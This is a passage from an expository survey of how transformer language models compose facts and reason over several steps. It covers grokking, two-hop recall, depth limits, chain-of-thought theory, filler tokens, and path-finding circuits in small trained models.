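Nanda and colleagues could then measure how much the network relied on the algorithm at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the algorithm developed, but the loss on new problems stayed high because memorised answers still interfered with the algorithm. Performance on new problems improved suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost most of what it had memorised.

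Grokking appears to be caused by weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Once the network answers all the training problems correctly, the loss changes the weights very little, but weight decay keeps pushing them towards the algorithm, which needs less total weight than the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never grokked. With enough training examples, the loss on training problems and new ones fell together, with no delay. Pretraining on a large and varied body of text probably resembles this last case more closely, at least for skills that the text exercises often.

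Training can also find solutions other than the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work and reports that other training settings produced different circuits for the same task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's path for the last digit also performs modular addition, with a modulus of 10 instead of 113, but Lindsey and colleagues describe its central step as a lookup table.

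### Learning to combine two facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found the same delay in a task resembling the question about Dallas. They invented 2,000 entities, each connected to others by 20 random facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on many two-step combinations of the form "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which follows from who his wife is and when she was born. They then tested it on combinations it had not seen.

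After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned nearly all its training examples but got at most 9% of the new combinations right. Its accuracy on the new combinations became almost perfect only after around 50 times as many steps. By then, the lower five layers looked up the first fact and stored the bridge entity, and the upper three used it to look up the second fact.

When the delay began, the bridge entity was already readable from the state at layer 5. Replacing that state rarely changed the answer at first but did so much more often later, so the model had the intermediate result before it made much use of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model initially memorised each combination as a whole, and that training gradually built the second lookup.

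They explain the change by counting how many facts each solution has to store. In their main experiment, training included about 274,000 combinations, or 7.2 for every fact available for combining. A model that memorises everything has to store these and the 40,000 facts, about 314,000 items in total. A model that combines facts needs one copy of the facts in the lower layers and at most another in the upper layers, so it needs at most 80,000 items. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses the same contrast between memorising and generalising circuits for modular addition.

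If this explanation is right, a higher ratio of combinations to facts should shorten the delay, and it did. With 18 combinations per fact, the model got 97% of new combinations right before it had finished learning the training examples. Adding more data at the same ratio did not have the same effect. More weight decay also shortened the delay, as expected.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of this account. It reports that, at least on familiar kinds of data, a model follows the same reasoning path before and after grokking, and that later training brings memorised facts into this existing path. Its experiments use a transformer that shares weights between layers, so the two results may describe different networks. Even if the path forms early, the efficiency argument can still explain why a model eventually prefers the shared solution.

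Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the facts out of all the combinations used in training, so their model learned these facts only individually. Even after two million steps, it could not combine them with each other. Training had not stored these facts in the upper layers because no training example had required them for a second lookup. The model did generalise when it had to compare two entities, a task in which neither lookup depends on the other's result.

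Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment and also mixed the two kinds of fact:

| First fact appeared in training combinations | Second fact appeared in training combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | succeed |
| no | yes | improve later in training |
| yes | no | fail |
| no | no | fail |

Only the second fact has to have appeared in combinations during training. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a fact appears alone, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into the right output. The upper layers therefore aren't trained to look up a fact from a bridge entity that the model has worked out itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained them to do this, using single facts presented as internal states, the failing cases improved substantially.

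They also tried a looped design, which passes the model's internal states through the same weights a second time. The layers that look up the first fact can then look up the second. This model succeeded in all four cases.

### Facts that language models learned separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether large language models have the same weakness. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included 450 worked examples of questions that combine two facts. They then asked the models new questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

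The models had learned the individual facts and did well when they could write out the first step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order in which the models stored the facts does not seem to explain the failure. If the layers that hold the spouse come after those that hold the birthplace, the model finds Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Llama 3 also failed when Balesni and colleagues enforced the right order by training the spouse facts only into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplace facts only into layers 12 to 24.

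The model did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also sometimes succeeded when the first fact was invented and the second was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught the model a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model knew the invented ones almost perfectly and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, though it should have answered close to 65% if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both.

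Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and didn't explain it, but the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation. Pretraining text probably used the real fact in many combinations, so the later layers could already look it up from a bridge entity. This case corresponds to the second row of the table, and the case with two invented facts corresponds to the last. The same idea would explain why storing the facts in the right order didn't help. The later layers had learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained the word "Hay", and may not have been able to use the representation of Hay that "Russ's spouse" produces. Balesni and colleagues had suspected that a representation suited to outputting a name may not work as the input to another lookup.

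Success on questions about real facts is harder to interpret, because the answer may appear in the training text next to the person or thing in the question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, exclude questions where this might have happened. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Balesni and colleagues summarise this work as finding that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of the success on ordinary two-step questions. They also compared several generations of models on real facts. Writing out the first step may help less as models grow, but larger models may also have memorised more answers.

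### Running out of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation can also need more layers than the model has. When a model recalls facts, it can complete far fewer steps than it has layers, because one lookup can take several layers and the model needs others to interpret the question and produce the answer.

Biran and colleagues found signs of this limit in questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 12 on average for these questions, compared with layer 9 for those it got right. The delay was smaller in three of the other models, and in the remaining two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier for questions they got wrong.

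To test whether another pass through some of the layers would correct the model's wrong answers, the researchers took the internal state at one position from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue from there. This gave the model more layers to finish the calculation and access to facts stored in the earlier layers. The procedure corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

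These figures reflect the best choice of layers for each question, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has about 500 pairs, so some corrections may be luck. Still, the finding fits well with the success of the looped design, which also lets early layers work on an intermediate result that the model would otherwise reach too late.

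A calculation that looks sequential may need fewer layers than it has steps. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions. If a network adds them in pairs and keeps adding the results in pairs, it needs only three rounds, because the additions in each round don't depend on one another. Sixteen numbers need one more round. But the number of rounds still grows with the input, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

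*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests this limit with problems like finding the order of a few cards after a long series of shuffles. Small transformers trained to answer immediately solved short problems, but when the series became too long for their depth, their accuracy fell to the level the paper's theory predicts for any fixed-depth computation. Writing out intermediate steps removed the limit.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah propose comparing architectures by their opaque serial depth, which they define as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps. They calculate upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. The bounds hold for any set of weights, but a trained model may use far less of the available depth.

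Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many sequential steps models learn to carry out internally through training in *The Depth Ceiling*. In their task, several paths of equal length lead away from one point, and the model has to name the first stop on the path to a given destination. It can do this by tracing the path back from the destination, one connection at a time, before it writes anything. They trained each model on paths of a single length and gave it feedback only on the final answer.

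A small eight-layer transformer learned to handle paths of up to three steps, and adding layers did not help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven from examples in the prompt, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4 on the task, so seven is a lower bound. They counted a length as solved if a model did detectably better than guessing with at least one number of paths, so a model could still be unreliable at a length it had solved.

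The limits come at least partly from training. Models trained on five-step paths could handle up to eight steps, yet models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long paths. A model can extend a method it learned on short paths to longer ones, but if it sees only long paths, training doesn't reward it until it gets every step right.

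## How written steps extend the computation

The models that Xu and colleagues trained could trace only a few steps of a path before they had to answer. If a model can write down each stop as it goes, a long path becomes a series of one-step problems. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought or a scratchpad.

### Output as working memory

Suppose a model with 32 layers works out only in its last layers that Dallas is in Texas. If it has to answer immediately, no layers remain to find the state's capital. If it writes "Texas" first, the word's embedding enters the first layer of the next forward pass, and all 32 layers are available to find Austin. Ten forward passes in a row can carry out a computation up to 320 layers deep, using the same weights each time.

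Writing an intermediate result also puts it in a form the model saw in training. In the study by Balesni and colleagues, for example, models could work out where Russ's spouse was born once they had written the spouse's name, "Hay", which had appeared with the birthplace in training.

A single token can't carry much information. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, it carries at most 16 bits, while the residual stream at one position holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. Attention passes those numbers only to higher layers, so the model has to spread a larger result over several tokens to get it back to the first layer.

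### Parity, one bit at a time

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The string 1011 contains three ones, so its parity is 1. To answer immediately, a model has to compute a function of all four bits, because changing any one of them changes the answer.

Alternatively, the model can write the running parity after each bit:

| Next bit | Parity so far | Token written |
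|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each new token depends on only two bits: the next bit of the string and the parity so far, which the model has just written as its previous token. The model writes 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Attention retrieves the two bits, and a feedforward network applies this four-case rule. The last token written is the answer. A string of 1,000 bits needs more written tokens but no more layers.

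### What written steps make possible

To find out how much this adds in general, theorists fix the number of layers, let the input length $n$ grow, and ask which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give the following answers:

| Number of written steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
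|---|---|
| none | at most those in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| about $\log n$ | at most those in $\mathsf{L}$ |
| about $n$ | all regular languages |
| about $n^2$ | also whether a path connects two points in a network |
| any fixed power of $n$ | exactly those in $\mathsf{P}$ |

$\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve on inputs of length $n$ with a number of gates bounded by a fixed power of $n$, including gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. $\mathsf{L}$ contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise in one pass, such as all strings with an odd number of ones. $\mathsf{P}$ contains the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of $n$.

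These results assume that the model's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to count positions. The upper limits apply to standard transformers. To prove that written steps reach the regular languages and $\mathsf{P}$, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that each attention head divides its attention equally among some positions and ignores the rest, that no position attends to itself, and that the network can rescale selected parts of its residual stream separately.

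The claim that a transformer needs written steps for some of these problems also depends on standard but unproved conjectures, one of which is that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ does not contain all regular languages.

Parity is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so the table does not rule out computing it in a single pass. But *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether a transformer can do this depends on its numerical precision. If it stores every number with the same fixed number of bits, however long the input, and rounds after every addition, then without written steps it can solve only problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and can't compute parity. Such a transformer therefore has to write steps to compute the parity of long enough strings, and this result does not depend on any unproven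 conjecture.

With $T$ written steps, the same low-precision transformer can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ simple logic gates can. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. The vector that marks a token's position also specifies the next gate and where to find its inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, the feedforward network applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a token that enters the first layer at the next step. This construction allows different weights for each input length $n$, and the size of its vectors must grow with $\log n$ to give every position its own mark.

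Li and colleagues also prove that about $\log n$ steps are too few to exceed the limits they derive for a single pass. With an input of 1,024 tokens, for example, $\log_2 n$ is 10, and ten written bits can form only 1,024 chains. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one whose steps are correct, with only a fixed amount of extra depth.

They then trained small transformers on several problems, including working out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. Theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve this problem for series of every length. Without written steps, the models' accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of the five objects. With written steps, even models with few layers did well.

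Li and colleagues also tested whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more labels to learn from. They trained other models to predict the same partial results at the input positions, without feeding those results back as tokens. These models did much worse on the rearrangement problem. On parity, however, one layer was enough without written steps at the lengths they tested.

### Learning from worked steps

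The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. Written steps make this easier too, even for predictors far simpler than a transformer. A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of its inputs and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. It can't compute the parity of even two bits, because no choice of weights gives 1 for 01 and 10 but 0 for 00 and 11.

The predictor can do so if it writes one extra token first. If the two bits are $a$ and $b$, this token $c$ is 1 when $a+b\ge1.5$ and 0 otherwise. The predictor then writes 1 if $a+b-2c\ge0.5$ and 0 otherwise. For 11, $c$ is 1 and $a+b-2c$ is 0, so the answer is 0. For 01, $c$ is 0 and $a+b-2c$ is 1, so the answer is 1. Both steps are linear, and the nonlinearity comes from choosing a definite token between them.

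In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proves that a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable set of worked examples. In training, each intermediate token is a label for the step that produces it and an input for later steps, so the predictor can learn each step separately.

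Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply two four-digit numbers, using examples that showed every step of long multiplication. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5, which had no such training. He attributes much of language models' power to next-token training on good data, and less to their architecture. But when he trained a transformer with 70 million parameters on the same worked examples, it got only 72% of the individual digits right, so the choice of network still matters.

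Worked steps can make learning far easier. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) study a harder version of parity in which only half the bits count, and the learner isn't told which half. For 32 bits, there are about 600 million ways to choose the 16 that count. Getting 15 of them right doesn't help, because the parity of any wrong set agrees with the correct answer for exactly half of all strings. A learner that sees only the answers therefore has almost no sign that it is getting closer.

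Before the final answer in each training example, Wies and colleagues add the parities of eight pairs of relevant bits, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight. Each of the first eight parities depends on two of the 32 bits, and there are only 496 possible pairs. They prove that a simple recurrent network trained this way can learn the whole task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the string's length.

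Without the steps, the number of updates grows exponentially for gradient descent that uses the exact average gradient over all strings. Other researchers have shown that some versions that estimate the gradient from samples can learn parity without this growth if the starting weights are specially constructed, but in practice starting weights are random. When Wies and colleagues trained a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base on the 32-bit task, it learned the task easily with the intermediate parities but had learned nothing after more than two million updates without them.

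When the model generates the steps itself, errors can add up, but Wies and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured with correct earlier steps as input. With 15 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

Writing fewer steps makes each one harder to learn. In Malach's analysis of parity, combining $k$ bits at a time reduces the number of written tokens by a factor of about $k$, but the known resource requirements for learning one step with methods like gradient descent grow exponentially with $k$.

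These guarantees assume that the training text includes the right steps, so somebody must already know the procedure and write it out. Some ordinary text, such as worked solutions in mathematics textbooks, includes the steps. But a line like "8633 = 89 × 97" omits them, and most factual text contains no step-by-step reasoning.

### Why ordinary text makes steps useful

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia article on France names the capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts mention France and its capital's climate together. A model trained on such articles can learn both facts well and still do badly when it answers the question directly. If it first writes that the capital of France is Paris, it can use both facts.

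The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Let $A$ be what the model knows, $C$ what it has to predict, and $B$ something in between. If $A$ tells us nothing more about $C$ once we know $B$, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A).$$

Suppose all three are either 0 or 1, $B$ matches $A$ 90% of the time, and $C$ matches $B$ 90% of the time. If $A$ is 1, the true probability that $C$ is 1 is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. A model that has never seen $A$ and $C$ together might guess 0.5. Even if it has learned both links as 86% instead of 90%, going through $B$ gives $0.86^2+0.14^2=0.76$, much closer to the true value.

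Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for any chain of this kind, predicting through the intermediate variables has less bias than predicting directly if the model has seen only neighbouring variables together. Their proof assumes that training also pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities, so the model predicts 0.5 for a pair it has never seen together.

The idea was tested on ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1, some of which influenced others. The networks were chosen because they had strong relationships between variables that weren't directly connected. A separate transformer with about 33 million parameters was trained on each network. Every training example listed the values of a small group of variables close together in the network. For each network, 25 strongly related pairs were deliberately kept apart, so that no example included both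 members of a pair.

They then gave the model the value of one variable from such a pair and asked it to predict the other. The model either answered directly or first wrote the names and values of other variables until it reached the target. They averaged its predictions over ten chains and compared the result with the true probability. The chains made the predictions significantly more accurate. Chains of irrelevant variables didn't help, so the gain came from the content of the steps and not just from the extra tokens.

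The advantage depended on the training examples. When the groups came from the structure of a different network, variables that appeared together often had little influence on each other, and the models couldn't learn reliable links to chain. When the examples listed nearly all the variables at once, chains gave no substantial advantage. Models trained on the right groups didn't need intermediate steps to predict strongly related pairs that had appeared together. Their direct predictions for these pairs had a mean squared error of at most 0.004, or a typical error of about 0.06.

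Local examples also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained on them reached its best accuracy with intermediate steps after about 200 million tokens. A model trained on all 100 variables at once, including the pairs in question, needed about 650 million tokens to do as well by answering directly.

The models produced useful intermediate steps even though no training example demonstrated reasoning and pretraining does not reward outputs for their consequences. Related variables appeared together in the training examples, so after writing one variable, the model tended to write others connected to it. When the examples grouped variables according to the correct network, 70% of the chains included a set of variables that accounted for the whole influence of the known variable on the target, compared with 34% when the groups came from the wrong network.

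However, averaging over one or two chains was less accurate than predicting the answer directly, and the advantage appeared only with more than three. Each chain commits the model to particular values for the intermediate variables, which may be wrong. That risk is smaller in the question about France, where the intermediate answer is nearly certain. The experiment also used only lists of variables with deliberately strong relationships. It shows that local structure is enough to make written steps useful, but not how much of the benefit in real language models comes from local structure.

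### Filler tokens

Meaningless extra tokens, called filler, might also help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) replaced written steps with a row of dots between the question and the answer. A dot carries no result back to the first layer, so adding ten dots leaves the 32-layer model with a depth of 32. But the dots give the model ten more positions at which the same layers can work in parallel.

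Filler therefore can't replace a chain of steps that depend on one another. If the number of dots is at most a fixed power of the input length, the transformer still can't solve problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. But a single pass without filler may not be able to solve every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and filler may help with the ones it can't.

In one task used by Pfau and colleagues, the model has to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item has several digits, which are added position by position, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The model can use each dot to add one pair of items and, in the next layer, to check whether a third item brings that sum to zero. At the final position, it can then check whether any dot has found a match. For 12 items,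 there are 66 pairs, and each can be checked independently of the others.

Transformers with four layers and 34 million parameters could learn this task with or without filler when it had six three-digit items. With 12 items, the models got 100% right with filler. Without it, they got 66% right, which was close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as long.

To check whether the dots contributed to the answer, the researchers froze every layer of a trained model except the last attention layer, which they retrained with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% when the layer had 60% of them. This fits the proposed method, because the full set had about twice as many dots as there were pairs to add.

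A second task gave the model a list of encoded numbers, followed by the key needed to decode them. The model couldn't compute the answer while reading the list because it didn't yet have the key. In this task, the filler repeated the encoded numbers after the key, so the model could decode each one at its new position. Accuracy was 78.7% without filler, 93.6% with it and 95.1% with written steps.

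In the multiplication experiments by Wu and colleagues, networks learned to use padding zeros without any demonstrations. But in the three-item task, models learned to use dots only if half their training examples included the written-out sums of the pairs. Models trained on dots alone got about 71% right, no better than without filler. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't help in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues point out that most written reasoning has this sequential form, so it wouldn't teach a model to use filler. Two studies from 2023 had found no benefit from filler for Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, and Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit either.

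More recent models do benefit from filler tokens. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 answered relatively easy math competition problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler, such as a row of numbers, before the answer, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. Accuracy was also about 51% when the prompt described the numbers as distractors, so the improvement doesn't seem to come just from an instruction to use them.

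*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) finds similar gains in two open models. On two-step questions about letter positions, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. On a task that required adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%, while counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%.

Filler placed before the question didn't help. A general effect of longer prompts could have appeared with filler in either position, but the causal mask prevents tokens before the question from receiving any information about it. The result suggests that the models use filler after the question to work on the answer. It doesn't show how they learned to do this, and their training may have included suitable examples or rewarded the skill in some other way.

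## Look-ahead in small models trained on paths, puzzles and games

When researchers train a small model from scratch on examples they generate themselves, they know what it learned from. They can then work out which way of looking ahead it has learned.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a model to find paths in trees. A tree is a network that branches out from one node, the root, so that every other node has exactly one parent. Here is a small one:

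```
          1
        /   \
       4     7
      / \     \
     2   9     5
        / \
       3   8
```

The model receives the edges in random order (4→9, 1→7, 9→8 and so on), then the goal, 8, and the root, 1. It has to continue with the rest of the path, which is 4, 9, 8. The first step is the hardest because the root leads to both 4 and 7, and neither edge shows which one leads to 8. Working backward from 8 is easier because each node has only one parent, so there is never a choice.

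The transformer had six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. On the small tree, its method would work like this:

| Layer | What attention does | Nodes held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's place in the edge list, and the goal to the last position | 8 |
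| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in 8 | 8, 9 |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in 9 | 8, 9, 4 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in 4 | 8, 9, 4, 1 |

The climb has now reached the root, where the path starts, so the next token is 4, the node just below the root. Computer scientists call this method backward chaining. After writing 4, the model moves to the new position, where it starts again from the goal, climbs as far as 4 and writes 9.

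Brinkmann and colleagues used a strict form of patching to test each layer's role in the climb. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. When they made such swaps for every layer, the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

So when this model writes 4, it has already found the 9 that comes next, and it needed the 9 to choose the 4. This resembles planning backward from a goal given in the prompt. The experiments don't establish forward planning, in which the model would use that earlier result to write the 9, because it looks for the 9 again before writing it.

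Six layers can climb only five edges because the first layer prepares the edge list. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at positions not otherwise needed, such as the commas in the list. In a deeper tree, the last position might climb from the goal, 12, to 10 and then 6, while a comma position climbs from 6 to 3 and then 14. Copying the comma's result to the last position then moves the climb up two edges. When the researchers replaced the states at these extra positions with states from another tree, predictions were unaffected on paths of up to four edges and hardly changed on paths of five, but became considerably worse on longer paths.

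The commas come before the goal in the input, so the causal mask prevents the model from using the goal to choose which climbs to compute there. The partial paths can also do little to help predict the edge list, because its order is random. They are therefore probably a case of pre-caching, although nobody has traced the gradients that produced them.

If this also fails, the model guesses. Its last two layers make nodes without children less likely, which rules out some dead ends. The guess works fairly well on long paths, because a long path in a tree of 16 nodes leaves few nodes for side branches.

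A single layer is enough if the model first writes out the path in reverse. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from the goal up to the root, recognise that it has reached the root, and then write the path from the root down to the goal.

### Learning one network by heart

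Brinkmann's model was given a new tree in every example and had to learn a procedure. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used the same graph throughout training and never listed its edges. Each training text gave a source, a target and a path between them. For example, "A C A B C" gives the path from A to C through B. The model then had to write paths for new pairs of nodes.

Two tables are enough to do this. An adjacency table lists the nodes each node leads to directly, and a reachability table lists the nodes from which each target can be reached. At every step, the next node should appear in both the current node's list and the target's list. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can follow this rule almost without error if its vector size grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

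They then worked out which tables training produces. In a simplified transformer, the logit of node $k$ is $M_{ik}+V_{jk}$ when the current node is $i$ and the target is $j$. The weights $M$ can serve as an adjacency table and the weights $V$ as a reachability table. Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of times a training path is at $i$ with target $j$, and $N_{ijk}$ the number of those times that $k$ comes next. The gradient of the total loss is

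$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_{ik}}=\sum_j N_{ij}\,p(k\mid i,j)-\sum_j N_{ijk},$$

where $p(k\mid i,j)$ is the model's probability for $k$. This is how often the model expects $k$ after $i$, minus how often $k$ really follows. If $k$ never follows $i$, the gradient stays positive and training keeps lowering the weight. If $k$ sometimes follows, the gradient turns negative once the weight is low enough, and the weight stops falling. The gradient for $V$ works the same way.

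The tables therefore record only what the training paths contain. Suppose the model was trained on the paths A→B→C and C→D→E, and A also leads to a dead end, X. A person asked for a path from A to E would join the two paths at C. But the model's list for target E contains only D and E, the nodes that followed C on the training path to E, so it gives no basis for choosing B over X.

Ordinary transformers trained on networks of 100 to 500 nodes had the same weakness. They were usually much less accurate on pairs that required joining several training paths, even with six layers and six heads. In the one-layer models whose weights the researchers examined, nodes that could reach a target but had never appeared on a training path to it scored almost as low as nodes that couldn't reach it.

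Wang and colleagues attribute the missing entry to the next-token loss. The loss is lowest when predictions match the frequencies in the training data, so they argue that adding B to the list for E would raise it. This explanation seems too strong. The model is never at A with target E during training, so its prediction there doesn't affect the loss. Adding B to the list would slightly raise B's probability at C and D, but the adjacency table can keep that probability very low because neither node leads to B. Learning the entry would therefore barely raise the loss, but it wouldn't lower it either, so training doesn't favour learning it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with facts that their model had learned but never had to use as a second step.

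### Merging sets of reachable nodes

If nodes can have several parents, working backward from the goal also involves choices. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers graphs of this kind, with one-way edges and no loops. The prompt listed the edges, a start and a goal, and the model had to name the next node on a path between them. Unlike a language model, most of these models had no causal mask, and each predicted only one node per prompt.

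The method that the researchers found can cover much more ground than climbing one edge per layer. Each node's position stores the set of nodes that can be reached from it. At every layer, a position copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. Take a chain that runs from 1 to 2 and so on up to 9. If each layer merges the largest sets available, they grow as follows:

| After layer | Reachable from 1 | Reachable from 5 |
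|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 6 and 7 |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 6 to 9 |
| 4 | 2 to 9 | 6 to 9 |

In layer 4, position 1 already has a set that ends at 5, so it copies everything stored at position 5. Four layers cover eight edges, while a single climb from the goal covers three. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer whose search distance also doubles with each layer, reaching $2^J$ edges after $J$ such layers.

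To test whether trained models work this way, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and swapped node names in the input to find what information each attention step depended on. The merging method accounted for almost all the examples they checked in the trained models, but not in an untrained one. The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have, which may be why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 steps but no more.

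What the models learned depended heavily on the training examples. Searches in ordinary random networks usually need only one or two steps, and a model trained on these networks did poorly on five-step searches, even though its training included some. Another model, trained on every search length equally often, was nearly perfect at all of them.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports a related effect in a simplified one-layer transformer trained to decide which nodes in a network are connected. The model learned a general method when connected nodes in its training networks were at most three steps apart. When the limit was four, some networks had connected nodes too far apart for one layer to handle, and the model began to rely on a rule of thumb instead. The general method also became hard to learn when training left out the networks with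 the longest distances the model could handle. Apparently, training on problems beyond a model's depth can reinforce guessing, and training only on problems that are too easy doesn't push the model to use its full depth.

Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer models for each network size, each from different starting weights. Even with well-chosen examples, the share of models that learned the task fell almost to zero as the networks grew. Larger models did not reliably need less training on networks of up to 31 nodes.

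When the models wrote out the search, three layers were enough at every network size tested, but training still became harder as the networks grew. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not teach future transformers to search, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently. Their warning about training is well founded for the setting they studied, but small models trained only on networks are a narrow basis for predicting what all future transformers will learn.

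### Finding the quantities a problem needs

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to ordinary text. They trained a model with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on computer-generated school math problems. A simple one might be: "Ann has 5 apples. Ben has twice as many as Ann. Cara has 3 more than Ben. Dan has 4 more than Ann. How many apples does Dan have?"

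The training solutions went step by step and included only the quantities needed for the answer, which here are Ann's apples and then Dan's. Once the model has written that Ann has 5, it could compute Ben's apples or Dan's next, but only Dan's belong in the solution. To choose correctly in a longer problem, it has to trace the dependencies back from the question, much as the path model works backward from the goal.

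The training problems had up to 21 operations, with their sentences in random order. All arithmetic was modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. Ye and colleagues generated so many different solution patterns that a model of this size could not have memorised them all. On new problems of the same kind, the model got 99% right and almost never computed anything unnecessary. It also solved most problems that were longer than any it had seen, up to 32 operations.

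They then used probes to look for the plan. At the end of the question, before the first step of the solution, a probe could predict whether a given quantity was needed. Its accuracy was between 95% and nearly 100%, depending on the length of the problem. More surprisingly, before the question had been asked, probes could also identify which quantities depended on which others, with about 99% accuracy even for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant.

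Ye and colleagues see this as a skill beyond what the training data require, and perhaps an early sign of general intelligence. Pre-caching is a more modest explanation. Until the question appears, any quantity might matter, so working out all the dependencies lowers the expected loss on the solution. Pre-caching explains less when the question comes first, and the probes did about as well in that version. But even then the sentences were in random order, so the model often couldn't yet know which quantities would matter.

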